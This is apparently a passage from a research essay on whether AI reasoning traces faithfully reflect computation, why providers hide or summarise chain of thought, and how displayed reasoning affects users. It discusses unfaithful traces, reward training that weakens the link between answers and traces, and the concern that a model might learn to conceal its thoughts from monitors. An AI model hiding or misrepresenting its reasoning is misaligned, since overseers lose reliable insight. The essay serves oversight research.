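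Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They checked the models' traces with a program that replayed each one line by line. The program rejected a trace if any step entered a wall, jumped to a non-adjacent cell, or closed a cell not yet discovered, or if the trace led to a different path from the one in the model's answer.

The researchers also shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with another maze's search. The table shows how the models did on new mazes of the kind they had trained on.

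| Type of maze | Traces used in training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None, only the path | 10.0% | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | From other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls, loops possible | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls, loops possible | From other mazes | 89.1% | 0% |

The models trained on the wrong traces learned to write out a search of some other maze and then produce a correct path through the one they were given. On mazes without loops, an irrelevant trace was far better than none. The trace must have helped in some way, but its content couldn't have guided the model through the maze, so the model must have found the path through a process the text did not describe.

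That work may not have been a search, since the network could have found the path in some other way. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't identify what the irrelevant traces contributed. When they mixed correct and irrelevant traces in a smaller training set, a few irrelevant traces made the model worse, but accuracy recovered as the irrelevant share approached 100%. They infer that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning.

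Models trained on correct traces were more reliable on mazes without loops, where nearly all of their correct paths came with valid traces. To test whether this held for harder mazes, the researchers trained another model on 50,000 mazes that took A* between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces, but on mazes that took 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8% did.

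Longer traces have more chances for an error, and a single error fails the check. But if errors occurred at a constant rate per token, about 78% of traces at the longest lengths would still have been valid. Length therefore seems to explain less than half of the decline, and the model also became less accurate line by line.

On the mazes with random walls, reinforcement learning raised the correct-trace model's success rate from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid traces among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the mazes without loops, success also rose, but validity stayed at about 98%. Rewarding correct answers therefore sometimes weakens the link between an answer and its written search.

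Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty on unfamiliar problems. The model wrote longer traces when A* needed longer ones on mazes like those in training, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.02 on mazes with random walls, so a long trace may just mean that the maze is unfamiliar.

Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a general language model with eight billion weights, though they caution that its unknown earlier training could have affected the outcome. So the finding isn't limited to models trained only on mazes, but it comes from fine-tuning on a single artificial task, which isn't how commercial reasoning models are trained.

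### When clean traces go wrong

Traces with no detours can also be wrong, even when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems. Two of the researchers, Palod and Kambhampati, had also worked on the maze study, so this is not an independent replication.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and the model must work out how many organs a salt marsh has. The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 equals 16. The training trace goes straight to the answer, as a refined trajectory does, calculating every quantity the question requires and nothing else.

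The researchers trained models with 124 million weights from scratch on problems that needed up to 15 operations, and tested them on problems that needed up to 23. A program checked that each step used quantities the model had already defined, took the right inputs and got the arithmetic right. It also checked that the trace ended with the quantity in the question.

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
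|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. The checking program couldn't parse 352 of these, so a reader might well have noticed that something was wrong. Another 384 had tidy definitions and correct arithmetic, but nearly all of them contained a step that used the wrong quantity. A reader could discover this error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

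Many of these errors were harmless by luck. In 234 cases, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or led to the same result. In another 119, the model later multiplied the error by zero. Coincidences like these are common when there are only 23 possible values, and would be rarer in ordinary arithmetic. The 31.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial model's correct answers have faulty reasoning.

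The models were also weaker than the ones they were meant to reproduce. At 23 operations, the original iGSM models reportedly gave correct answers with valid traces 76.8% of the time, while those trained by Puduppully and colleagues did so only 39.7% of the time. Doubling the training raised this to 41.3%. Better models might not show such a large gap.

A valid trace was still good evidence that the answer was right. At 23 operations, the published counts imply that about 94% of answers with valid traces were correct, compared with 32% of the rest. However, a correct answer is not enough to show that the trace is valid.

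Puduppully and colleagues also repeated the experiment with irrelevant traces, taken from other problems. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace but answered 81.7% of problems within the training range correctly, which the paper treats as a striking sign that a trace can play no part in reaching the answer. A model trained to answer without any trace did better, at 87.6%. Most of the test problems were short enough to solve without written steps, so the irrelevant text seems to have added nothing. On problems with 15 operations, the model with irrelevant traces scored 19.9%, the one without traces 24.7% and the one with correct traces 98.8%.

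In the maze results, by contrast, irrelevant traces helped a great deal. The researchers suggest that harder word problems need more calculations in sequence, whereas the unfamiliar mazes mainly had a different layout. If so, the content of a trace matters most when a task needs more consecutive steps than the network can do internally.

But a trace doesn't have to be readable to be useful. In another test, the researchers scrambled only the opening part of each training trace. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model still reached 74.9% accuracy on problems with 15 operations, about three times the score without a trace. The scrambled part still contained all the names and numbers, in random order, and the model could apparently use them.

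### What a clean trace shows about the search

When a model is trained only on traces without unnecessary steps, its own short, direct traces may reflect that training rather than good planning. "Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1" trained its models on such traces, using iGSM problems. The models calculated only the quantities a question required, and the paper interpreted this as a sign that they had worked out in advance what they would need.

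To find out how much the training text mattered, Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, only 40.2% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When a tenth of the training traces were clean, the figure was 73.9%, so the original model's ability to avoid unnecessary steps came largely from its training examples.

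In training, the question was always about the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When the researchers asked about an earlier one instead, the model sometimes kept calculating towards the original target. Among correctly answered problems with 20 operations, the share of traces with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more irrelevant information, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. At least 89% of the unnecessary quantities were part of the calculation leading to the original target. Still, more than 90% of traces had no unnecessary steps, so the model usually adjusted to the new question. The test therefore weakens the case for planning but doesn't refute it.

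Developers who train a model on refined trajectories, which leave out failed attempts, should expect it to leave them out of its own traces too. The absence of mistakes in the text therefore reveals little about how the model found the answer.

A clean trace can still be a good argument. A reader who can check every step, as in a mathematical proof, and only wants to know whether the answer is right may not need the failed attempts. The failed attempts matter more when the reader wants to know whether the model guessed, what alternatives it rejected, or how it would behave on a slightly different problem.

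The traces that are easiest to interpret may also not be the best for training. Puduppully and colleagues describe work by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, who fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions and found that the traces that produced the most accurate models were not the ones people found easiest to interpret. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems.

Most of these experiments used small models trained on a single task, and neither the maze study nor the word-problem study measured whether a trace faithfully recorded the model's computation. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to the most capable systems, which learn from far more varied text. DeepSeek's published example is more direct evidence about a large model, though it shows only what a summary omits. DeepSeek printed both the closing summary and the reasoning, which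 includes a change of method and a moment of doubt. A reader given only the summary would see a correct solution and have no reason to suspect either.

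## What do developers show of a model's reasoning, and why do they hide the rest?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the raw chain of thought of the models they host. For recent models, their APIs return no reasoning text by default, and developers who request it get only a summary. The companies' reasons include competition, harmful content and the need for reasoning that monitors can trust. Most of these are better reasons for hiding the text from the public than from outside evaluators.

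The table shows what developers receive besides the answer.

| Model | By default | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) | Full text, apart from some harmful passages | – |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Summary | Full text, by arrangement with the sales team |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later models (Anthropic, from April 2026) | Nothing | Summary |
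| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Nothing | Summary |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google, 2026) | Nothing | Summary |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight, August 2025) | Full text | – |

### How Anthropic went from full text to none

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its raw reasoning visible to users. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) explains that this would help people check answers, and that researchers had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its replies to look for deception. Anthropic also wanted people to see the search itself, because the reasoning was interesting to read. Staff with backgrounds in mathematics and physics recognised their own habits in it, such as exploring many branches and checking an answer two or three times.

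But Anthropic called the display a research preview and promised to weigh its benefits and drawbacks again for later models. Three months later it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and used a smaller model to summarize their long chains of thought. Anthropic reported that this was needed only about 5% of the time, because most chains were short enough to show in full. That figure probably understates what readers lost, because the summarized chains were the long ones, which have more room for failed attempts.

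Anthropic's August 2025 documentation gives "preventing misuse" as the purpose of the summaries. A company statement in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) describes the change as a way to keep reasoning visible "while better securing our models", but neither phrase specifies the threat.

The next change came in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). It gave developers finer control over how much the model reasons, but the API stopped returning a summary of the model's reasoning by default. Developers who don't change this setting have no reasoning to show users.

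Anthropic now offers two settings that show some of Claude's reasoning. One returns a summary that a different model writes and Claude never receives. The other, still in testing, returns only short progress updates during a long task. In the documentation's example, Claude is investigating why a login test fails. Claude reports that the program never refreshes an expired token and that it is about to fix this. Claude writes such notes for the person watching, so they contain its latest finding but not necessarily the explanations it considered and rejected. Even these notes reach the developer in summarised form.

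The documentation also includes a sample summary for a request to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary gives Euclid's method and the three divisions that lead to 21. If Claude had first tried to factor both numbers and given up, the summary might look the same. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but a failed attempt may not count as a key idea.

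Users can't reliably get the hidden reasoning by asking the model for it. Recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. The API labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic tells developers to instead read the separate thinking output, which contains only a summary of the reasoning.

### Reasoning that customers store but can't read

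Customers often have to store reasoning they can't read. A language model keeps no memory between API requests, so the customer's program normally sends back the earlier conversation each time. Suppose Claude is working on the login problem, asks the program to open a file, and stops to wait. The program then sends the file's contents along with a thinking block, a piece of data that includes an encrypted copy of Claude's full reasoning so far. Anthropic's server decrypts the copy, and Claude continues from where it stopped. If the block came with no readable text and the customer added some, the server would ignore the added text.

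The encrypted copy includes any explanation that Claude tried and rejected before it opened the file, and that explanation can affect the rest of the work. Recent Claude models also keep the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, and OpenAI's models have done so by default since GPT-5.6. An idea that the model abandoned several questions ago can therefore influence its current answer, even though the user never saw it.

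### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has shown summaries of its models' reasoning since it introduced o1 in 2024, although the o1 announcement included chains of thought from an early version of the model for several difficult problems. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI returns a summary only on request, and may require the customer's organisation to verify its identity first.

OpenAI's summaries can sound like the model thinking aloud. In one example from the documentation, a developer asks for the capital of France. The first-person summary describes considering a hint at the charm of Paris, then choosing a short, direct answer. DeepSeek warned that first-person reasoning may lead users to trust a model too much, and a first-person summary could have the same effect.

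The summaries are also much shorter than the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. The non-empty summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, and the reasoning behind them was typically about 4.2 times as long.

Google does much the same. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, the API returns only the final output unless a developer turns on "thought summaries". A summary may still be empty if the model did little reasoning or if the reasoning consisted of images. The response always includes an encrypted version of the reasoning. In one sample response, the model generated 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 tokens of output, so almost two-thirds of what it wrote was hidden. Google advises developers to study the summaries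 to understand a model's failures. The page gives no reason for withholding the full text.

### Models whose reasoning anyone can read

Whoever runs an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 or gpt-oss, decides how much of its reasoning to show, and the company that trained it can't withhold the chain of thought.

OpenAI says the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss is meant for analysis and safety research by the people who run the model. The company's recommended format has separate fields for the raw reasoning and a summary, so a program can store the reasoning and display only the summary. When OpenAI published the format, it said its hosted models would not offer the raw text "for the time being". The format can already deliver raw text, so OpenAI hides its hosted models' reasoning by choice.

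Researchers who need to compare a model's visible and internal reasoning often have to use open-weight models. Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) limited their experiments in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* to such models because they could record the internal text there, and because the major providers' terms restrict attempts to extract it from closed models. As a result, outsiders know less about the reasoning of the most capable closed models than about that of weaker open ones.

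### Keeping reasoning free of pressure to please

OpenAI made its best-known argument for hiding the reasoning when it introduced o1. It said that a hidden chain of thought might let it monitor a model for signs of manipulating a user. This would work only if the text was readable and faithful, and if the model had "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so OpenAI concluded that it couldn't train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. Without such training, the reasoning might contain things that OpenAI didn't want users to see, so the company hid it.

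Most of this argument is about how to train the reasoning and has little to do with who reads it. A user who reads a finished chain of thought doesn't change the model. The case for hiding the reasoning also assumes that a developer will come under pressure to make it more pleasant if customers can read it. This is plausible. DeepSeek, for example, let the public read R1's reasoning and also trained the model to reason in a readable, first-person style that the company thought users would prefer.

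Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can resist the pressure, at least for a while. It trains Claude to have a particular character, but it didn't apply this training to the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so that the model could think whatever it needed to. It published the reasoning anyway. Anthropic also raised the more speculative concern that a model might learn during training that its thoughts would be displayed, and begin to hide some of them. Researchers have since tested whether pressure on the reasoning text distorts it.

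Critics also found a tension within OpenAI's announcement. It rules out training the chain of thought to comply with policy, but shortly before that it describes "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" as an effective way to teach human values. OpenAI had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% of a set of difficult harmful requests, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o, an earlier model. The two models differ in other ways, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement, but OpenAI clearly had a reason to influence what the model wrote.

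The two passages are compatible if OpenAI taught the model the rules but never rewarded or penalised its reasoning for obeying them. The model could then consider breaking a rule and decide against it, and a monitor could read both steps. Alternatively, OpenAI may have planned the hands-off approach for later models. The announcement contains too little about o1's training to show which explanation is right. If OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning that applied the rules, it shaped the model's reasoning to some extent even without a reward.

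Critics also objected that OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons, alongside user experience and the option of monitoring. Some suspected that the monitoring argument was mainly cover for a fear that competitors would train on the reasoning. This is hard to prove because the announcement doesn't rank the reasons. But of the three, competition is the clearest reason to hide the text from every customer, since a competitor can open an account.

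OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning has disadvantages. To compensate, it trained the model to repeat any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer. This might preserve a helpful observation that the summary omits. It helps less if a reader wants to know what the model tried and rejected, because a failed attempt seldom seems useful once the model has found a solution.

### Protection against copying

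A chain of thought is valuable to competitors because training another model on it can improve that model more than training on answers alone. The ratios that Lu and colleagues report imply that a small model scored roughly twice as high after training on a larger model's full reasoning as after training on answers alone, and about 1.3 times as high as after training on summaries. People do reuse public reasoning this way. For example, the public dataset OpenThoughts contains about 114,000 examples, with R1's reasoning as well as the answers to the problems.

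The companies have become more open about this concern. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps* (2025) reports that Anthropic, in a draft blog post, said it showed summaries partly to protect "competitive advantages". Its published announcement of Claude 4 doesn't mention this. Zhang and colleagues recount that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several competing labs of large-scale campaigns to collect its models' output and train on it. Google and OpenAI have also reported distillation attempts.

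Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict even the encrypted copies of the reasoning, and both cite distillation as the reason. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that, on several recent models, new API accounts can no longer edit the messages, instructions or tools around a thinking block during a conversation. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every account. Anthropic accepts that such edits have legitimate uses and suggests alternatives. OpenAI removes the hidden reasoning if a developer switches to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family.

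These rules can inconvenience honest developers. If a developer starts a task with Claude Fable 5.2 and moves it to the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, the second model can't read the first one's reasoning. It may repeat attempts that the first model already ruled out, and the developer can't warn it because they couldn't read the reasoning either.

Hiding the text also gives incomplete protection. Zhang et al. and Lu et al. both found that outsiders can partly recover or reconstruct hidden reasoning, well enough to help train another model.

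This weakens the argument for hiding but doesn't refute it, since even imperfect protection may make copying slower and more expensive. However, hiding may obstruct oversight more than it obstructs copying. Someone training a model needs text that teaches well, even if it doesn't record what the original model did. In the maze experiments, for example, models benefited from search traces that belonged to other mazes. An overseer needs the actual record, including the failed attempts, and could be misled by a plausible reconstruction.

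Concern about copying also doesn't explain why Anthropic stopped returning summaries by default, since anyone who wants to collect them can still turn them on.

### Harmful content and confidential instructions

Anthropic anticipated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning might occasionally include harmful material about cyber attacks, weapons or child safety, even when the final response was harmless. It therefore encrypted the relevant part of the reasoning and displayed a notice that the rest was unavailable. The company intended to do this rarely, and only where the potential for harm was high. Its API still has a type of block for reasoning that it withholds for safety reasons.

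This approach lets readers know that something is missing, whereas a summary can leave out a passage without any sign. But a company that publishes raw text has to find every harmful passage in it, and the text may be long and disorganised. Controlling what goes into a short summary is probably easier. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI gives safety as its reason for showing only summaries. OpenAI also describes how its summariser reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content before users see it.

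Anthropic raised the related concern that malicious users might study a model's raw reasoning to find better ways around its safeguards. The reasoning might also reveal a developer's private instructions, which is a good reason to hide it from users of the developer's product, but not from the developer, who wrote those instructions.

All these arguments apply to particular passages. Failed attempts at a calculation are usually neither dangerous nor confidential, so harmful content alone doesn't justify hiding them all. A company could reply that no filter is reliable enough for it to publish the rest. Anthropic relied on a filter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but expected greater risks with more capable models. It introduced summaries with Claude 4, whose abilities had also led the company to adopt stricter safety controls.

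### Readability and speed

Anthropic expected some users to dislike Claude's raw reasoning. The text sounded more detached than Claude's usual replies, and it included incorrect and half-formed thoughts, which some people would find useful and others frustrating.

Readers might also mistake the text for a full explanation. Anthropic's research suggested that models very often base decisions on factors they don't discuss in their reasoning. A summary doesn't solve this problem, because the summariser can't include a factor the model never wrote down.

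People's preferences differ, so the readability argument supports giving them a choice. A product could show a summary first and let interested users open the full text. Studies of how people read such text would be needed to determine how much users would gain from this.

Anthropic gives speed as the main benefit of returning no reasoning. If the API omits the summary, the answer begins to arrive sooner because the server doesn't have to send the summary first. This suits a program that sorts emails or extracts dates from documents, where nobody would read the reasoning.

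Hiding the reasoning can make a model feel slower to someone waiting at a screen. In its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by mpt.solutions, Anthropic warns that in products that used to show the reasoning as it arrived, the new default "will appear as a long pause before output begins". The progress updates Anthropic is testing would fill some of that pause during long tasks.

A server could send raw text as the model writes it, while a second model has to produce a summary, so speed isn't a reason to prefer summaries. Anthropic describes the added delay as minimal.

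### Which reasons apply to outside evaluators

Preventing copying is the strongest reason to hide the whole chain of thought from the public, because a company can't easily tell which customers intend to train on it. Harmful content is a good reason to hide parts of it. Readability and speed justify hiding it by default, as long as users can change the setting.

Evaluators read long, untidy text as part of their work, so readability and speed give a company no reason to withhold a model's reasoning from them. Harmful content is also a weak reason, because evaluators may need to see the very passages that a company would remove for the public. If a model declines to help someone build a weapon, for example, an evaluator may want to know whether it had worked out the dangerous steps and withheld them, or never got that far. The evaluator can't tell from a summary that omits those passages.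 Evaluators also don't need to see customers' confidential instructions, since they can write their own test cases.

OpenAI's monitoring argument, if anything, supports giving evaluators access. If reasoning that hasn't been trained to look acceptable can reveal that a model is manipulating people, independent evaluators could use it for the same purpose as the company. One risk is that the company might respond to an evaluator's criticism by training the model to write more acceptable reasoning. But it could make the same mistake with its own monitors' findings. It can avoid the mistake in both cases by not using the findings to train the reasoning text.

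The risk of copying is a stronger reason than the others to withhold raw chains of thought from evaluators. An evaluator could leak the text or pass it to another developer, and each additional reader makes this more likely. But a company knows who its evaluators are, and it can bind them by contract, limit how much they copy, or have them read the text on its own systems. The companies in METR's pilot risk assessment shared raw chains of thought under agreed terms, so they evidently considered the risk manageable. The risk of copying is therefore a reason to set conditions on evaluators' access, but not a strong reason to deny it.

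## What do users gain or lose when they cannot see the backtracking?

Users who can't see a model's failed attempts lose a clue to its uncertainty, a chance to correct it early and a way to see what they are paying for. It is less clear whether they also make worse decisions. Human studies have compared whole formats, such as raw reasoning and summaries, but have not tested the effect of backtracking separately.

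### What a failed attempt can reveal

In the earlier puzzle of making 24, the abandoned attempt 8 × (5 − 2) shows that the model overlooked the 9. A rejected idea can also show that the model was unsure what the user meant. In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) give the example of a user who asks for the "brother animal of a fox". The model's reasoning includes a note that the question is ambiguous and may come from a children's book. A user who reads this can confirm or correct the guess immediately. Conklin and North propose a workspace where users could mark such a passage and have the model continue from the correction, but their prototype can't yet pass edits back to the model.

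Frequent backtracking may also be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found fewer words that signal rethinking in correct attempts than in incorrect ones, for every model and benchmark tested. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tested how well eight models find explanations for evidence, found more uncertainty and backtracking in the middle of reasoning chains that ended in wrong answers.

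Difficult problems may explain part of this pattern, because they lead to more errors and more backtracking. But failed attempts can also cause later errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) took incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, deleted the failed branches and had the models continue from the rest. The models reached the right answer significantly more often than when the failed branches stayed in. A user who notices a bad start could get a similar benefit by opening a new conversation.

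Experiments on activations also link backtracking to uncertainty. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three open-weight models. Each time a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then calculated the average difference between the activations at high and low ratings. Adding this difference to a model's activations made it less likely to backtrack, and subtracting it made backtracking more likely. In one model, the probability that a word such as "wait" came next fell by 22 percentage points when they added the difference and rose by 36 when they subtracted it.

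However, most visible doubt in that study did not change the answer. About 87% of runs contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed between five and nine times on average before stopping. A user who took every "wait" as a warning would distrust many answers that the model never changed. *ARBOR* (2026) found little connection between abandoning a branch and getting the final answer wrong. Readers may therefore learn more from what the model abandoned, and why, than from how often it went back.

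### Why the raw text may not help

Raw reasoning is often long and hard to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a chain of thought. Several complained about its length, and four struggled to connect premises to conclusions where the model had corrected itself or branched. But one participant deliberately searched the repetitive passages for mistakes, so untidy reasoning can also help a reader who knows what to look for.

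In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's raw traces the least comprehensible and most mentally demanding format, and found summaries easier. These ratings measure how pleasant a format is to read, which may have little to do with whether it helps people catch errors.

Displayed reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six participants accepted an AI agent's incorrect result because the process seemed reasonable to them. Participants also wanted the display to highlight alternative paths. Displayed reasoning can affect trust even when it doesn't record a search. *Watching AI Think* (2026) gave a chatbot visible "thinking" designed to seem either emotionally supportive or expert, and found that this changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic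 it seemed.

### Raw reasoning compared with a summary

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether different explanation formats help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

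The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
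| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the paper's results, seeing the raw reasoning raised people's acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This does not support the paper's conclusion that raw reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The paper also states that only the two-sided arguments improved on the bare answer in both respects, but the summaries did too, by smaller amounts.

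These differences are all fairly uncertain because each group made only about 200 judgments. The gap in overall accuracy between raw reasoning and the bare answer could easily be due to chance.

Participants found the raw reasoning helpful 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided argument. When they found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing reasoning may therefore serve as a warning. But participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have rated it low because they had already rejected the answer.

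The effect also seemed to depend on what people knew. On problems they couldn't solve, accuracy was higher with raw reasoning (58.9%) than without it (46.7%). On problems whose answers they claimed to know, accuracy was lower with raw reasoning (63.6%) than with the answer alone (80.0%). The second comparison probably rests on few judgments, because the researchers chose problems that participants were unlikely to solve.

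A larger study found no clear benefit from displaying reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten problems in the style of a law school entrance exam. People who saw summaries of the reasoning did about as well as those who saw only answers. Conklin and North summarize the overall result as higher user ratings without better performance. The full reasoning appeared before the answer and the summary appeared beside it, so timing as well as content could explain a difference between those groups.

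### When the user knows something the model doesn't

Displayed reasoning can also discourage people from using their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided which job candidates to hire. They made their own decision, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final decision. In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the AI had ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI didn't have it.

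With this extra information, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The extra rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. The gains with reasoning may be smaller partly because seeing it had already slightly improved people's decisions in the first half.

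The study doesn't show how people respond to backtracking, because the long version contained three lines of reasoning that all reached the same recommendation, and the brief version kept only the first. Participants may have seen that agreement as confirmation, whereas a failed line of reasoning might have reminded them that the AI could be missing something.

Other research suggests that a short statement of uncertainty could provide some of the benefit of visible doubt. *What large language models know and what people think they know* found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers without helping them judge accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

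*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that participants wanted such indicators of certainty, and that how the reasoning appeared on the screen had no significant effect. But a user couldn't learn from a confidence score of 60% that the model had nearly left out the 9.

### People rarely notice what is missing

A user who sees only a cleaned-up account may not realise that anything is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral judgment of an illustrated scenario, along with its reasoning. Some people saw sound reasoning. For the others, the researchers had removed an important step or added a contradiction or an invented detail.

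Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of the apparent detections were probably guesses. Missing steps reduced trust much less than the other errors did.

The steps missing in this study were ones the argument needed. A summary that omits a failed attempt can still be a complete argument, so users would probably find that omission even harder to notice.

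Confident wording, such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", also made people less likely to report errors than neutral wording, although their trust in the model was about the same. Li and colleagues warned that a provider's summary may remove hedging along with the backtracking. If the summary also makes the remaining text sound more certain, users may check that text less carefully.

Clean reasoning helps readers who only need to check the steps. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six reasoning formats with 50 participants. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the inserted errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct examples. With a plan followed by a solution, they located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct examples. Yet slightly more participants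 preferred the planned format overall, so a company that chose its display by user preference might make errors harder to find.

These examples averaged fewer than four steps, and each led to a correct answer before the researchers inserted any errors. The result supports simple text over elaborate structure, but it may not apply to thousands of words of raw reasoning. The researchers also asked participants where the reasoning changed approach, and participants picked a step in 45% to 64% of responses, depending on the format. This doesn't show whether they could spot backtracking, because the measure counted any chosen step and the changes included moving from a plan to its execution.

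### The missing experiment

None of these studies separates the effect of seeing backtracking from the effect of seeing reasoning in general. The comparison between R1's raw reasoning and its summary comes closest, but the two also differ in length, detail and style. Conklin and North plan to compare ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning, and their workspace, but that would also test the raw reasoning as a whole.

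A better experiment would start with traces in which a model really did backtrack, half of them ending in wrong answers. Researchers could find the failed attempts with a prompt like the one in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, which asks a model to list each backtracking step and explain the choice. Participants would see the same answer with one of four versions of the reasoning:

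- the full trace;
- the trace without its failed attempts;
- the trace without its failed attempts, with enough accurate explanation added to match the original length;
- the trace without its failed attempts, plus one line on what each attempt was and why the model dropped it.

Comparing the full trace with the lengthened one would separate the effect of backtracking from that of length. The last version would test whether a short note is enough. The failed attempts should come from the model, because attempts inserted at random by researchers would not help readers judge whether the answer was right.

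The researchers should measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and test whether participants can name a constraint the model overlooked. They would need about 390 judgments of wrong answers for each version to have a good chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 54% to 44%. That means roughly 100 people per version judging four wrong answers each, which is four times the group size in the study by Palod and colleagues.

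### Debugging prompts and stopping loops

Failed attempts can show developers what is wrong with their instructions. Suppose a developer asks a model to extract the date from each invoice, and it sometimes returns the due date. The raw reasoning might show that the model also considered the issue date, couldn't tell which one the developer wanted, and guessed. The developer could then fix the instruction by adding a single word. If they saw only the answers, they would have to find the ambiguity by trial and error.

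In models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the displayed reasoning opens with a few lines that are more detailed than the rest. Anthropic describes these lines as particularly helpful for improving prompts. Claude Mythos Preview summarises from the first token, so developers who use it don't get them.

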